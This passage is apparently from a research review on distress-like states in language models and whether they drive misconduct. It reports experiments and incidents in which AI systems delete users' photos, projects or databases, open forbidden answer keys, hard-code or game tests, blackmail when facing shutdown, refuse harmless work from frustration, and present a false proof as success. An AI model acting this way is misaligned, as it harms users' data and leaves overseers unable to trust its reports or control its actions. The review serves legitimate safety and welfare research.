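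It is less clear that the direction represents harm to the model in particular. The gap between mistreatment and the other speaker's suffering persisted when the researchers gave the model the identity of a nurse, Marie Curie or a talking teapot, and when they swapped the roles of user and assistant. The direction may therefore track harm to whoever speaks next. Emilio Ferrara of the University of Southern California, in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, compared identical insults aimed at the assistant, a coworker and the user. In the largest of three models, insults to the assistant produced the highest readings in 15 of 64 layers, mostly early ones, while harm aimed at other people produced the highest readings in the late layers.

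### The button task

The main behavioural experiment borrows from research on whether injured animals will dose themselves with painkillers. It runs as follows:

1. The researchers fine-tune three sizes of Qwen 2.5 on 1,684 examples that remove stock denials of feeling, because the larger models otherwise recited these instead of choosing. The examples mention neither buttons nor pain.
2. A system prompt tells the model that it has two buttons, with neutral names such as "guitar" and "piano", and describes what each one does.
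3. A user message arrives from one of 101 scripted scenarios, while the researchers add the pain direction at one layer.
4. The model has to answer with the name of one button.
5. In some runs the relief button switches the steering off. In others it secretly does nothing. The model sees only the word "Done."
6. The conversation continues and the model chooses again. At the third choice the researchers swap the two descriptions, to catch a model that is merely repeating itself.

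Other runs used a random direction or no steering. In the original pairs, the harmful button came with a promised benefit. In one pair, for example, the harmful button "relieves your pain" but deletes the user's files, while the other flips a switch connected to nothing. Under pain steering, the 32-billion-parameter model chose to delete the files in 30% of trials and the user's photos in 55%. Without steering, it never chose to delete either.

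Later comparisons left out the promise. The table shows the share of first choices that were harmful, for the 32-billion-parameter model except where noted.

| Harmful option and its alternative | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| The same, 72-billion-parameter model | 0% | 11% | 22% | 54% | 51% |
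| Delete another model's weights, or do nothing | 0% | 21% | 10% | 44% | 58% |
| Delete its own weights, or do nothing | 5% | 21% | 9% | 58% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| Delete the user's photos, or delete their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |

Pain steering produced harmful deletions in 51% to 94% of trials, against 0% to 5% without steering. Sadness steering produced nearly as many as pain when the alternative was to do nothing, but far fewer when the alternative was the lamp. Fear steering produced at most slightly more deletions than steering in a random direction, and often fewer. Because the unsteered model almost never chose these deletions, the trials could not show whether fear reduces them, though the results are roughly what one would expect if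 fear makes a model cautious. A choice between carrying out a harmful request and declining it left more room for a decrease, since the unsteered model complied 9% of the time. Compliance instead rose to 34% with fear, 41% with random directions and 60% with pain.

Other kinds of bad behaviour hardly changed. The pain-steered model almost never sent the user a false answer, and it agreed with false claims less often than the fear-steered model did. It ended the conversation in only 4% of trials, which gives little support to the braking view's prediction that a distressed agent withdraws.

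Ferrara reran the comparison with the lamp and got almost the same result. The 32-billion-parameter model deleted the photos in 83% of trials under pain and 16% under sadness. Without fine-tuning, it deleted them in 80% and 29% of trials, so the fine-tuning did not create the effect. The effect was weaker in the 7-billion-parameter model, which deleted the photos in 44% of trials under pain and 20% under sadness before fine-tuning. Both teams tested only Qwen models on this task, and nobody has shown the same choices in another model family.

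### Whether the models were seeking relief

The pain-steered model did not seem to be trying to end its state, since a promise of relief made it less likely to choose a button. It chose a button that only deleted the photos 75% of the time, but this fell to 55% when "relieves your pain but" was added before the same deletion. When relief caused no harm and the alternative did nothing, the pain-steered model chose relief only 56% of the time, compared with 86% for the unsteered model.

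An unsteered model avoids harmful buttons, so switching the steering off restores that habit. This is a simpler explanation than relief-seeking for what models did after pressing a harmful relief button once. The two larger models pressed it again in 24% to 72% of trials if the first press had really removed the steering, and in 88% to 97% if it had not. This gap had looked like good evidence for relief-seeking, but in the 32-billion-parameter model it was nearly as large with a random direction (52 points) as with a pain direction (58 points). Results with a harmless relief button also support the simpler explanation. The same model pressed that button again in 99% of trials after real relief and 98% after fake relief, although after real relief it had nothing left to relieve.

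*Steering, not relief-seeking* (Allchin et al., September 2026) replicated and extended the task and reached the same conclusion, as Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge. Exploratory tests with unlabelled buttons also found no relief-seeking, but they are weaker evidence because a model may not have detected that pressing a button changed anything.

### Lost inhibition, a character, or disruption

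Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that pain steering disrupts harm avoidance: the model gives less weight to consequences, for the user and for itself. That accounts for part of the data. Suppose the model's leaning toward the harmful button is

D = b − wH

where H is how harmful the button is, w is the weight the model gives to harm, and b is any other pull toward that button. The chance of pressing it is then 1/(1 + e^−D). If steering only removed harm avoidance, w would fall to zero, and with b also at zero the model would choose at random, pressing the harmful button half the time.

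In Ferrara's original pair of buttons, one offered relief but deleted the photos. The steered model without fine-tuning pressed that button in 92% of trials when its description came first and 16% when it came second. The average is 54%, about what we would expect from a model that ignored the consequences and usually took the first button. Choosing to delete the photos rather than the spam folder in 94% of trials, however, requires a D of about 2.75, so something must be drawing the model toward the harmful option.

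Follow-up questions suggest that this may be a fixation on the harmful option rather than a preference for harm. The researchers asked separately which button would be "better" to press and which would be "worse". The unsteered model always named the harmless button as better and the harmful one as worse. The steered model named the harmful button in answer to both questions on 52% of prompts, and it never called that button better without also calling it worse.

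The results fit badly with the crudest word-association explanation, in which a pain direction draws the model to any text about suffering. If that were the cause, the button giving the user "a painful zap" would gain the most from pain steering. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it gained 18 points over random directions, while deleting the photos gained 39. A subtler form of word association may still play a part. In *What the ‘AI Torture Chamber’ Debate Got Wrong About the Research*, Salvaggio (2026) describes this kind of steering as a signal that pushes models toward pain-related language, and points out that the paper makes no claim of conscious pain.

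Another possibility is that the model is writing a self-destructive character. When the researchers steered models as they completed neutral sentences, such as one about putting receipts in a drawer, the models wrote about being worthless, unloved and a failure, and hardly mentioned bodily pain. A character like that might well erase themselves, and a taste for destruction would explain why the model is drawn to harmful actions. But such a character might also be expected to lie or leave, which the steered model rarely did. Tagliabue and colleagues leave role-play open, and none of their button controls excludes it, though a user whose photos were deleted has lost them either way.

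They also suggest a parallel with animals that stop trying to escape after inescapable shocks. This would explain why the steered models neglect relief, but not why they so often pass over the button that does nothing, which seems the natural choice for a passive agent.

General disruption is the easiest explanation to test, and the results differ by model. Under pain steering, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy stayed at 69% on factual questions and was 99.6% on simple two-option questions. The researchers also tried 100 random directions on four of the comparisons without a promise of relief, and no more than five matched the pain direction's effect on any one comparison. On the five harmful buttons that did promise relief, 22 of the 100 matched or exceeded it. The 72-billion-parameter model answered only 76.5% of the simple questions correctly under pain steering, compared with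 100% without it, so disruption could account for much more of its behaviour.

The steering also works only within a narrow range of strengths. At half the working strength, most choices stayed close to those of the unsteered model. At one and a half times that strength, the effect of button order reversed, and the model chose the photo button more often when its description came second. A stable motive would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

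### A state that models do not report

Companies might hope that a distressed agent would say so before it did any damage. To test this, Ferrara added the pain direction while a model read and answered a neutral task, then asked in a new turn whether anything had changed. The model could choose pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing.

A steered answer may contain gloomy words, and a model could read those and guess. To separate guessing from access to the state, Ferrara asked about the same transcript twice, once with the steering re-applied to the earlier text and once with the text alone. The quantity of interest is the difference:

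excess = P(names the emotion | state and text) − P(names the emotion | text alone)

In this experiment, the smaller models almost never named the right emotion with the state present when they failed to name it from the text alone. This did not happen in any trial for 106 of the 108 combinations of emotion, dose, wording and model. Qwen 2.5's 32-billion-parameter version did not name pain in any of 2,880 steered trials.

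Keeping the steering on during the question made little difference. At about the dose used in the button task, models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports. At a higher dose they began to write despairing prose whatever the subject. Llama 3.1 8B named pain in 37.8% of reports about itself and in 38.3% of its judgements of a neutral passage by someone else.

A probe reading the activations just before the report could still distinguish pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, compared with 58% to 77% when only the altered text was available. Fine-tuning on 80 tasks taught the models to name the state on every new task. But when Ferrara, in a separate test, trained Qwen to report six states and then presented five others, it named those correctly in 0% to 6% of trials and called sadness "pain" every time.

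Ferrara steered the 32-billion-parameter model toward pain in the button task, then asked it for 1,212 reports. None mentioned pain, including the 373 requested after the model had chosen to delete the user's files or photos. In the 7-billion-parameter model, re-applying the state lowered the rate of pain reports after harmful choices to 5.8%, compared with 15.2% from the transcript alone.

A rule telling an agent to stop and call a human when it notices it is distressed would therefore have done almost nothing here. This is a problem for the braking view, because escalation is one of the ways distress is supposed to make an agent safer. A developer would do better with a probe or a second model reading the agent's output. An unsteered copy recognised pain in 15% to 79% of the high-dose answers. The probe's accuracy was measured on strong, artificially injected states, and weaker natural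 ones would be harder to detect. These are also fairly small models, and larger ones may be better at reporting their internal states. Even in these models, fear was sometimes easier to report than pain. Under strong fear steering, Qwen's 7-billion-parameter version named fear in 37% of reports about itself and in only 8% of its judgements of a neutral passage.

### Choices that follow hidden valence

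A state can also influence later choices without leaving any visible sign. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) had models describe two imaginary places six times each, using meaningless labels such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers then ran the finished text through the models again and added a positive or negative direction only during the passages about one zone. They turned the steering off before asking which zone the model would continue in.

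The words were identical in every condition. The only difference lay in the model's cache, where it stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that it need not compute them again. The researchers measured the model's preference for the steered zone S over the unsteered zone U as

m = log p(S) − log p(U)

and subtracted the value of m obtained from an unsteered cache. In five of seven models the preference rose and fell with the dose. It was nearly absent in a model without assistant training and appeared mainly during preference optimisation, the stage that trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

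Steering the passages that described a visit shifted the model's own choice by about the same amount when the visitor was a woman called Maya as when it was the model. The negative state seems to attach to the place, whoever was there, so the finding does not quite show a model avoiding its own bad states. The evidence so far covers only meaningless labels. If the effect extends to real work, an agent might avoid a tool or a file because of the state it was in when it last used it, and the reason would not appear in the log. That could prevent harm or cause it, depending on what the agent avoided.

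One model, OLMo-2-32B, also had a tool that cleared an unexplained "adjustment" to its internals. It used the tool on about 35% of turns under full negative steering, 21% at half strength, and about 7% under random directions. In one of the turns when it used the tool, it wrote that as an AI it had no personal experiences, but cleared the adjustment anyway. It showed no clear preference for positive steering.

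This model removed a negative state, which the pain-steered models did not. When Tagliabue and colleagues ran the same protocol with the pain direction, OLMo used the reset tool on 2% to 5% of turns, less often than under random directions. The comparison is loose because the runs were separate. Still, the negative direction came from passages about distress, frustration, weariness and dread, and such states would plausibly prompt a change of course more than a sense of worthlessness would. Nobody has tested whether a model would break a rule to reach the reset tool.

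### Hostile conversations without steering

Without steering, the two larger models almost never pressed a harmful button, although the smallest pressed the ones that promised relief in 20% to 49% of trials. Mistreatment alone did not change this for the 32-billion-parameter model. Tagliabue and colleagues took 140 conversations in which a user gaslights, insults or dismisses the model, all of which raise the pain reading, and offered it the button that deletes the user's photos. The model never chose it in 560 first choices. If those choices were independent, the 95% upper limit on the true rate would be roughly 3/n, or about 0.5%. Choices within one conversation are not independent, so it is safer to set n to the 140 conversations, which gives a limit of about 2%.

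The most likely reason for the difference is the dose. In the button task, the steering vector was more than half as long as the activations, and a vector half that length had little effect. The steering that made Qwen3.6-27B cheat on impossible tasks used doses of 12.5% to 25%.

Removing the pain direction also left replies to hostile users essentially unchanged in 24 of the 25 models. This is weak evidence that the direction does nothing, because the models mostly answered abuse by agreeing or by reciting that they have no feelings, which left little distress to remove. Deleting someone's family photos is also an extreme act, so a model that never does it under abuse might still commit a smaller offence, such as opening an answer key it was told not to open.

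## Distress caused by ordinary prompts, with and without a way out

Jhaveri and colleagues tested whether repeated rejection by a user would be enough to make Gemma 3 27B break rules. They did not alter the model's activations, so any distress-like state came from the conversation.

### Rejection and the answer key

The researchers wrote 72 scenarios and ran each one three times. The user sends up to seven messages, which either reject Gemma's answers or are neutral. Gemma then gets a chance to misbehave. Depending on the scenario, it can claim to have solved an impossible puzzle, open an off-limits answer key, agree with a false claim, or quit.

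Gemma misbehaved in 49% of runs after seven neutral messages and in 65% after seven rejections. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 11 to 20 percentage points. Almost all of the increase came from opening the answer key, which the model did 38 percentage points more often after rejection. In one run it wrote that it had exhausted all logical approaches and added, "I will now use the file-reading tool to access the answer key."

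If distress acts as a brake, quitting should also have risen. Jhaveri and colleagues count quitting as misconduct but don't report a separate rate for it. If using the answer key accounts for almost all of the increase in misconduct, the other three kinds combined barely changed, so quitting could have become much more common only if false claims or false agreement became much rarer. The experiment therefore shows a clear increase in cheating and no sign of a comparable increase in quitting.

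It is less clear that distress caused the cheating. From seven rejections, the model can also infer that its approach is failing and that the user still wants an answer. An agent with no distress-like state might use the answer key for that reason alone, as the agent in the toy model did when its chance of honest success fell. The neutral messages control for conversation length but not for this information.

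The probe readings help a little. Seven rejections raised the frustration reading by about 1.2 standard deviations, each of which went with a rise of 0.27 in the log-odds of misconduct. If the association were entirely causal, frustration would account for a rise of

0.27 × 1.2 ≈ 0.32

in the log-odds, while the total rise was

ln(0.647 / 0.353) − ln(0.492 / 0.508) ≈ 0.64

That is about half. The same calculation for desperation gives about 60%, but the two readings probably overlap, so the shares cannot be added. Both shares are also likely to be too high, because a conversation going badly for some other reason could raise both the readings and the misconduct. The researchers chose some of the statistical controls during the analysis, and weak steering toward desperation did not reproduce the effect.

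The change in behavior was also fairly narrow. After rejection, Gemma was no worse at correcting arithmetic errors than after neutral messages. But Gemma may be unusually unresponsive. It was one of two models, out of seven, whose choices did not reliably follow hidden valence in Berg and Kaiser's experiments.

### How rejection produces distressed language

*Gemma Needs Help* measured how readily different models express distress. The researchers gave nine models a puzzle or question, rejected each answer for up to eight turns, and collected 4,000 responses per model. Another model found the most negative passage in each response and rated it from 0 (no negative emotion) to 10 (a complete breakdown). Gemma 3 27B scored 5 or more in over 70% of its eight-turn conversations, compared with below 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

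Gemma's average distress score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. When the researchers replaced the rejections of its answers with messages such as "Continue" and "Okay", the score stayed at about 1.7, although the puzzles were still impossible. The impossible puzzles did not produce distressed language unless someone also told the model that it was wrong.

Seeing its own earlier replies also made Gemma's responses more distressed. In another version, the researchers kept the rejections but hid the model's earlier answers from it. By the fifth turn, about 14% of responses scored 5 or more, compared with about 80% in the ordinary version. This fits the finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has no lasting mood that carries over from one sentence to the next. If a model reconstructs its state from the text so far, each despairing reply would make later replies more likely to be despairing.

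In *Gemma Gets Help*, Shah and Africa took conversations in which Gemma was already frustrated and rewrote its earlier replies in a calm tone, but high frustration returned within five to seven further rejections. They also found that insults such as "Are you stupid?" produced no more frustration than plain rejection, apparently because the model blamed the user instead of itself.

Jhaveri and colleagues compared several ways of upsetting the model, each with a matched control conversation. Scores are averages on the same kind of 0-to-10 scale.

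| Conversation | Rejections | Frustration | Frustration in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible puzzles | 7 | 5.83 | 3.08 |
| Ordinary requests | 4 | 4.58 | 0.33 |
| A user who dismisses answers and changes the requirements | 7 | 3.17 | 1.00 |
| A user in a personal crisis | 0 | 0.58 | 0.00 |

The judge's score fell to nearly zero after one neutral turn, but the model's answers to a questionnaire about negative feelings stayed elevated. The probes also diverged from the judge's ratings. The frustration probe did not change significantly on the impossible puzzles, where the judge rated frustration high, and the desperation probe rose most in the crisis conversations, where the judge rated frustration very low. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that rejection produces several related states, so "distressed" could mean different things in studies that use different measures.

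*Gemma Needs Help* did not test whether Gemma performs worse when distressed, though they also cite it as evidence that it does. Its main puzzles had no solution, so accuracy could not fall, and its scores measured emotional language. The most extreme replies were plainly useless, with broken sentences and strings of crying faces. Yet some distressed replies correctly stated that the puzzle had no solution, even though a prompt had assured the model that one existed. To measure the effect on performance, researchers would need to set solvable problems after rejections and after neutral messages. The arithmetic check by Jhaveri and colleagues came close to this and found no decline.

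There were a few signs of refusal. Gemini 2.5 Flash told one user, "I will no longer attempt to generate a prompt based on your feedback". The researchers consider such refusals a risk because a more capable model might also refuse a safety-critical instruction from a user it perceives as hostile. They did not count the refusals. The request Gemini refused was harmless, so its refusal shows withdrawal from a frustrating task rather than better judgement about harm.

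Post-training seems to determine how strongly a model reacts. When the researchers had models continue a reply from a neutral opening, 2% of Gemma's continuations expressed high frustration before post-training and 6% did afterwards. Qwen and OLMo had similar emotional tendencies to Gemma before post-training, but none of their continuations expressed high frustration afterwards.

Dhoot, Shah and Africa, in *failing to ragebait the new gemma*, found that Gemma 4 became somewhat more frustrated with each rejection but stayed far calmer than Gemma 3. When they replaced the first six replies with frustrated ones, Gemma 4 quickly stopped sounding frustrated, while Gemma 3 continued. They do not know what Google changed. Gemma 4's written reasoning stayed dispassionate even as its replies grew more frustrated, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning and replies grew more frustrated together. Gemma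 4's frustration may therefore be mostly a matter of tone, though these measurements have wide error bars.

Repeating the answer-key experiment with Gemma 4 would provide a useful comparison. If, after seven rejections, Gemma 4 opened the key as often as Gemma 3 did but showed much less frustration, the information in the rejections would better explain the behavior. If it opened the key less often, that would give some support to the distress explanation, although the two versions differ in many other ways.

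### Frightening stories and harmful requests

Researchers have also tried to make models anxious by giving them upsetting text unrelated to the task. In 2024 Coda-Forno and colleagues found that anxiety-inducing prompts amplified models' biases, and that stronger prompts had larger effects. The following year Ben-Zion and colleagues adapted clinical training materials into first-person stories meant to induce measurable anxiety in language models.

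Kuznetsov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used these stories in *FreakOut-LLM* to test whether anxiety weakens a model's refusals. They placed a story, such as one about a combat ambush or a home invasion, in the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions. They then sent one of 520 harmful requests. A separate classifier, which did not see the story, judged whether the model had complied. The table pools results from ten models.

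| Text in the system prompt | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 1.81% |
| Neutral | 1.58% |
| Relaxing | 1.61% |
| Stressful | 2.61% |

Stress increased compliance with harmful requests by about one percentage point. The effect was clear in five of the models and largest in Qwen3-8B, where compliance rose from 1.25% to 3.77%. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-mini and Phi-4 showed no clear change. Relaxing stories made no difference, so this experiment doesn't support the idea that calm makes a model more willing to do harm, at least in single replies.

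Frightening stories made a small Qwen model more willing to help with harmful requests, which does not fit well with the prediction that fear makes models more cautious. By contrast, in experiments by Tak and colleagues, prompts to act out fear almost stopped a Qwen model of similar size from gambling. Being cautious about losing money may not make a model cautious about causing harm. The methods also differ, since Tak and colleagues asked the model to behave like a frightened person, while the stories only described frightening scenes.

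Anxiety may not be the cause. A story about combat brings violence into the conversation, which could make a harmful request seem less out of place. The comparison also uses only five stressful texts and two neutral ones, about a two-chamber legislature and how to use a vacuum cleaner. The main statistical test treats thousands of replies as independent even though they share these few texts, so its result is better evidence about these particular texts than about stress in general.

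Kuznetsov and colleagues measured something like an anxious state in five open models by calculating how much probability each model gave to anxious or depressed answers on standard questionnaires. Across 22 versions of the texts, these scores correlated with harmful compliance, with absolute values of 0.70 or more. But the stressful texts scored high on both measures and the others scored low, so much of the correlation could simply reflect the difference between the two groups. It would be more informative to test whether, among the stressful stories, the most upsetting ones also produced the most compliance.

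### When an agent can stop or report a problem

An agent that keeps failing can behave well only if it has an acceptable alternative to succeeding. Several experiments have added such an alternative and counted how much misconduct remained. Most did not measure emotional states, so they show how having an alternative affects conduct but not that distress makes agents use it.

In the *ImpossibleBench* tests with contradictory requirements, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the larger software tasks. Its instructions told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, but it had no way to end the task. It had to keep working for a fixed number of turns and received a failure message after each unsuccessful attempt. When Zhong and colleagues let it end the task by submitting a phrase that flagged the problem for a human, its cheating rate fell to 9%. The same change reduced o3's rate from 49% to 12%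 but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Instructions alone can sometimes prevent most cheating. On smaller, single-file problems, replacing a loose prompt with the strict one reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%, but o3's only from over 85% to 33%. A way out may matter more in long tasks, where an agent that has noticed the problem must still fill its remaining turns.

In *ImpossibleBench*, models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard tasks, possibly because tricks are easier to find in simple code. This result does not fit well with the idea that a long struggle pushes agents into cheating.

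Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested the effect of a way out separately from the effect of a rule. Eight recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted nine programming problems with faulty checking software that could reject a correct solution. The agent had a tool for reporting the fault to an independent authority, a written policy that prohibited editing the tests or hard-coding answers, both, or neither, with 360 runs in each of these four conditions.

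In an earlier study, Gomez (2025) gave ten models an escalation channel in a blackmail scenario. The next table shows the result alongside those from the coding experiments.

| Task | What the agent received | Misconduct without it | Misconduct with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible software tasks, GPT-5 | A way to stop and flag the task | 54% | 9% |
| Impossible software tasks, o3 | A way to stop and flag the task | 49% | 12% |
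| Faulty checkers, eight models | A reporting tool | 23.6% | 15.0% |
| Faulty checkers, eight models | A written policy | 23.6% | 9.7% |
| Faulty checkers, eight models | A reporting tool and a written policy | 23.6% | 5.3% |
| Blackmail scenario, ten models | An escalation channel | 38.7% | 1.2% |

In the coding study, the policy did more than the tool. The tool alone divided the odds of cheating by 2.14 and the policy alone divided them by 4.10. If each works independently of the other, the two together should divide the odds by

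2.14 × 4.10 ≈ 8.8

The actual figure was 9.2, so the combination worked about as well as expected from its parts. Some of the tool's effect may come from its instructions, which told agents that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests. Gomez acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of the option from the effect of this advice.

Agents that reported a fault rarely cheated in the same run. This happened in only 2 of 154 cases. Cheating was already fairly uncommon in these conditions, but if reporting and cheating had been unrelated, we would expect about 14 such cases:

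0.15 × 59 + 0.053 × 95 ≈ 14

Agents made 59 reports with the tool alone and 95 with both the tool and the policy. With the tool alone, the number of runs with cheating fell by only 31 compared with the runs that had neither. So not every report replaced a cheat, and many probably came from agents that would have behaved honestly anyway.

Agents could report a problem to a human and carry on working. They solved 50.6% of problems with neither measure and 52.5% with both. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported more often than any other model, and its runs with a report lasted longer than its other runs. This restraint differs from the kind in the braking argument, in which a discouraged agent withdraws effort.

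Agents in every condition could have mentioned the faulty checker in their submitted answer, but they did so in only 12% of runs. Their reasoning or code comments showed some concern about the checker in 44%. Gomez also cites Luo and colleagues (2026), who gave 13 models tasks they could not complete and found that most of the models stopped in fewer than half of the cases in which they should have.

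Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated somewhat more often with the tool alone, and more often with the policy alone, than with neither. When agents had both the tool and the policy, only two Gemini models cheated. The three OpenAI models almost never edited the test files, perhaps partly because they had no text editor in this study.

The escalation channel prevented blackmail almost as completely as steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 toward calm did, even though the channel did not change the models' emotions directly. It could have worked in at least two ways. An agent facing shutdown may hope that a report will get the decision reviewed, and so have less need for a threat. Or having another option may reduce the desperation itself, since desperation vectors seem to respond to situations in which options are running out.

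Probe readings could help distinguish these possibilities. If the desperation reading stayed high while blackmail disappeared, the channel would be changing what a desperate agent does. If the reading also fell, the channel might be preventing desperation. The difference matters for deployment because an agent that remains desperate could still be dangerous when it meets a problem the channel does not cover.

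### Models that leave conversations

In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) gave models three ways to leave a conversation: a tool that ends it, a phrase with the same effect, and a question between turns about whether the model wants to leave. They had three open models continue real conversations that users had had with ChatGPT. The models left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the method.

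These rates are probably too high. Models left more often when the earlier replies in a conversation came from a different model, which may have inflated the figures up to fourfold. About 22% of the departures in response to the direct question were false positives. After allowing for both problems, the researchers estimate rates of 0.06% to 7%.

Some departures followed treatment that raises distress readings in other studies. Models left abusive users, and Qwen2.5-7B sometimes left after a user correctly pointed out a mistake. It accepted the correction but seemed to lose faith in its ability to give accurate information. That looks like discouragement leading to withdrawal, as the braking view predicts. But models also left over disgusting content, requests to play a role, and users who insisted on being the assistant. Ensign and colleagues did not measure the models' internal emotional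 states, so the reasons for leaving are inferred from the situations and from what the models wrote.

The study also found that leaving and refusing are separate tendencies. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, made two Qwen models refuse less often but tended to make them leave more often. The models left without refusing in up to 34% of responses, compared with 0% to 2% normally. An exit might therefore stop some harmful conversations that the model fails to refuse.

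That figure needs some care, because a model that leaves often writes nothing else, so there may be no answer to check for a refusal. For the tool and the phrase, the researchers used an approximation for each prompt:

P(leaves without refusing) ≈ P(leaves) × P(does not refuse)

They measured the chance of refusal in separate runs with no exit available. The approximation assumes that leaving and refusing are unrelated for a given prompt. If a model mostly leaves when it would otherwise have refused, an exit would stop fewer additional harmful requests than estimated.

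Ren and colleagues (2026) come closer to linking an emotional state with leaving a conversation. According to *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), they tried to measure models' "experienced utility", Daniel Kahneman's term for how good or bad an experience is while it is happening. They took no position on whether the models feel anything. They found that models tended to keep good conversations going and were more likely to end negative ones. The researchers' different measures of wellbeing also agreed more closely in larger models.

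This supports a connection between negative states and withdrawal, but only in conversation. A model could leave an abusive chat at the first opportunity and still edit a failing test so that it passes, which is why Jhaveri and colleagues link functional welfare to goals. A model also gives up nothing by leaving a chat, whereas an agent that stops work gives up the goal it was pursuing.

### Distress and an exit in the same experiment

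Shah and Africa told Gemma 3 27B that it could delete itself with a command if it became too frustrated, then rejected its answers for up to 20 turns. The command did not actually do anything. By the last turn, the model had used it in 49% of conversations about mathematics and 36% of those about ordinary requests. It almost never used the command when the user accepted its answers for the same number of turns.

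This is good evidence that a history of rejection can lead a model to take an exit, but the prompt makes the result hard to interpret. The instructions linked the command to frustration, so Gemma may have been following that suggestion in response to its own frustrated replies. In some conversations it wrote that it was being tested. Its language also changed late in the conversations, when it often called itself "this unit" and described deletion as a procedure, as though filing a request with its developers.

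When the user still rejected every answer but added praise and told Gemma it was getting closer, self-deletion on mathematics problems fell to about a quarter of its previous rate. This fits Carver and Scheier's theory that bad feeling depends on the rate of progress rather than the distance from the goal.

Conversations that reached turn 20 under encouragement had higher average frustration than those that did under plain rejection. Shah and Africa suggest that encouragement suppresses frustration until it breaks out more violently. But under plain rejection, many of the most frustrated conversations had already ended in self-deletion. A simpler explanation is that more of the frustrated conversations under encouragement lasted long enough to be counted.

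Whether self-deletion counts as restraint is also debatable. It stops the agent from cheating on the task, but it would have destroyed the model if the command had worked. The safety of an exit depends on what happens when the agent uses it. If the command had deleted the user's project instead, the same urge to stop would have caused the kind of damage that, according to the braking view, distress should prevent.

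Gemma 4 never deleted itself in the tests by Dhoot and colleagues. If distress makes models use exits, a calmer model may need another reason to stop when a task is impossible. The coding experiments suggest that clear instructions and a reporting tool can provide that reason, but nobody has compared Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 on those tasks.

The toy model from earlier shows why distress and exits should be studied together. After several failures, the trick scored 4 and stopping scored 2, so the agent cheated. A good reporting channel might raise the score for stopping to 5, and the agent would then stop. But if failure has also made the agent desperate enough to give the rule less weight, the trick scores 7 and the agent still cheats. An exit could therefore greatly reduce misconduct on average but fail in the runs where desperation is strongest.

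Researchers could check this by giving the same model either rejections or neutral messages, with or without a reporting tool, and then offering it the answer key. For each version they would calculate the effect of rejection on cheating:

D = P(cheats after rejections) − P(cheats after neutral messages)

If rejection is dangerous mainly because the agent is trapped, D should be large without the reporting tool and close to zero with it. If rejection weakens the agent's regard for rules, D should stay well above zero even with the tool. Probe readings before each choice would show whether the agents that use the tool are distressed or calm. The scenarios Jhaveri and colleagues used would need only a reporting tool and a scoring rule that doesn't treat an honest decision to quit as misconduct.

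## Distress and misconduct in training runs and deployed agents

Training logs, deployment records and public incidents show what struggling agents do when no researcher has steered them or scripted a user to reject their work. Some agents cheated, some kept trying, and others quit, destroyed work or called for help. The most informative records concern Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic measured its emotion vectors during several episodes. For most public incidents, the only evidence is the text the agents wrote.

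| Case | What went wrong | What the agent did next | Emotion readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, algebra problem | The inequality could not be proved | Presented a wrong proof | Yes |
| Mythos Preview, broken tool | Commands returned no output | Tried 847 times, then apologised | Yes |
| Mythos Preview, answer thrashing | It kept writing a word it did not intend | Usually recovered, sometimes returned an empty answer | Yes |
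| Mythos Preview, internal use | The task seemed too difficult | Refused to continue | None reported |
| Gemini, coding | Repeated failure | Deleted the project | None reported |
| Replit's coding agent | Unclear | Deleted a live database | None reported |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, simulated shop | It misjudged when a delivery would arrive | Closed the business and wrote to the FBI | None reported |
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | Very hard test problems | Cheated together and broke into another company's systems | None reported |

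### How often agents express distress

Anthropic had language models rate the emotional tone of Mythos Preview's transcripts on a scale from strongly negative to strongly positive. The tone was negative in 3.6% of the training environments Anthropic sampled (practice tasks, each with its own tools and scoring) and in 1–2% of cases in deployment. It was strongly negative in at most 0.01% of cases.

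Nearly all of this distress came from failure. In training, the main triggers were repeated failure, sometimes on broken tasks, and long stretches of reasoning that went in circles. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, 97% of the conversations in which existing models expressed negative emotion involved both a failed task and criticism from the user. Signs of distress are therefore useful for finding badly designed tasks, and Anthropic sometimes used them for that during training. But the records contain hardly any distressed agents that were not also failing, so it is hard to tell from them what distress does by itself.

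Agents are also taking on longer tasks, which gives them more time to fail. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, reported in June that current agents can recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, a task that would take people weeks.

In simulated conversations, the older models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 became more distressed with each round of criticism, while Mythos Preview and other recent Claude models generally did not. The best-known public incidents date from 2025, so they may not reflect how agents now sound when they fail.

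### Presenting a false success

The closest match to the accelerating view is a transcript in which Mythos Preview had to prove an algebraic inequality that could not be proved. The model quickly noticed that the problem was underspecified but attempted the proof anyway. Its "desperate" reading rose steadily and stayed high while it wrote "ugh" and "I'm stuck", said it was giving up, and then kept trying.

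Then the model settled for a trivial case by setting the free variables to zero. Suppose the problem is to prove that a + b ≥ c, but the letters are never defined. Setting all three to zero gives 0 ≥ 0, which is true but proves nothing about other values. The desperation reading fell when the model committed to this approach. The model went over the approach 56 times, and the reading spiked again when it briefly doubted that the approach would work. Near the end, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings rose as the model confidently presented an incorrect final proof.

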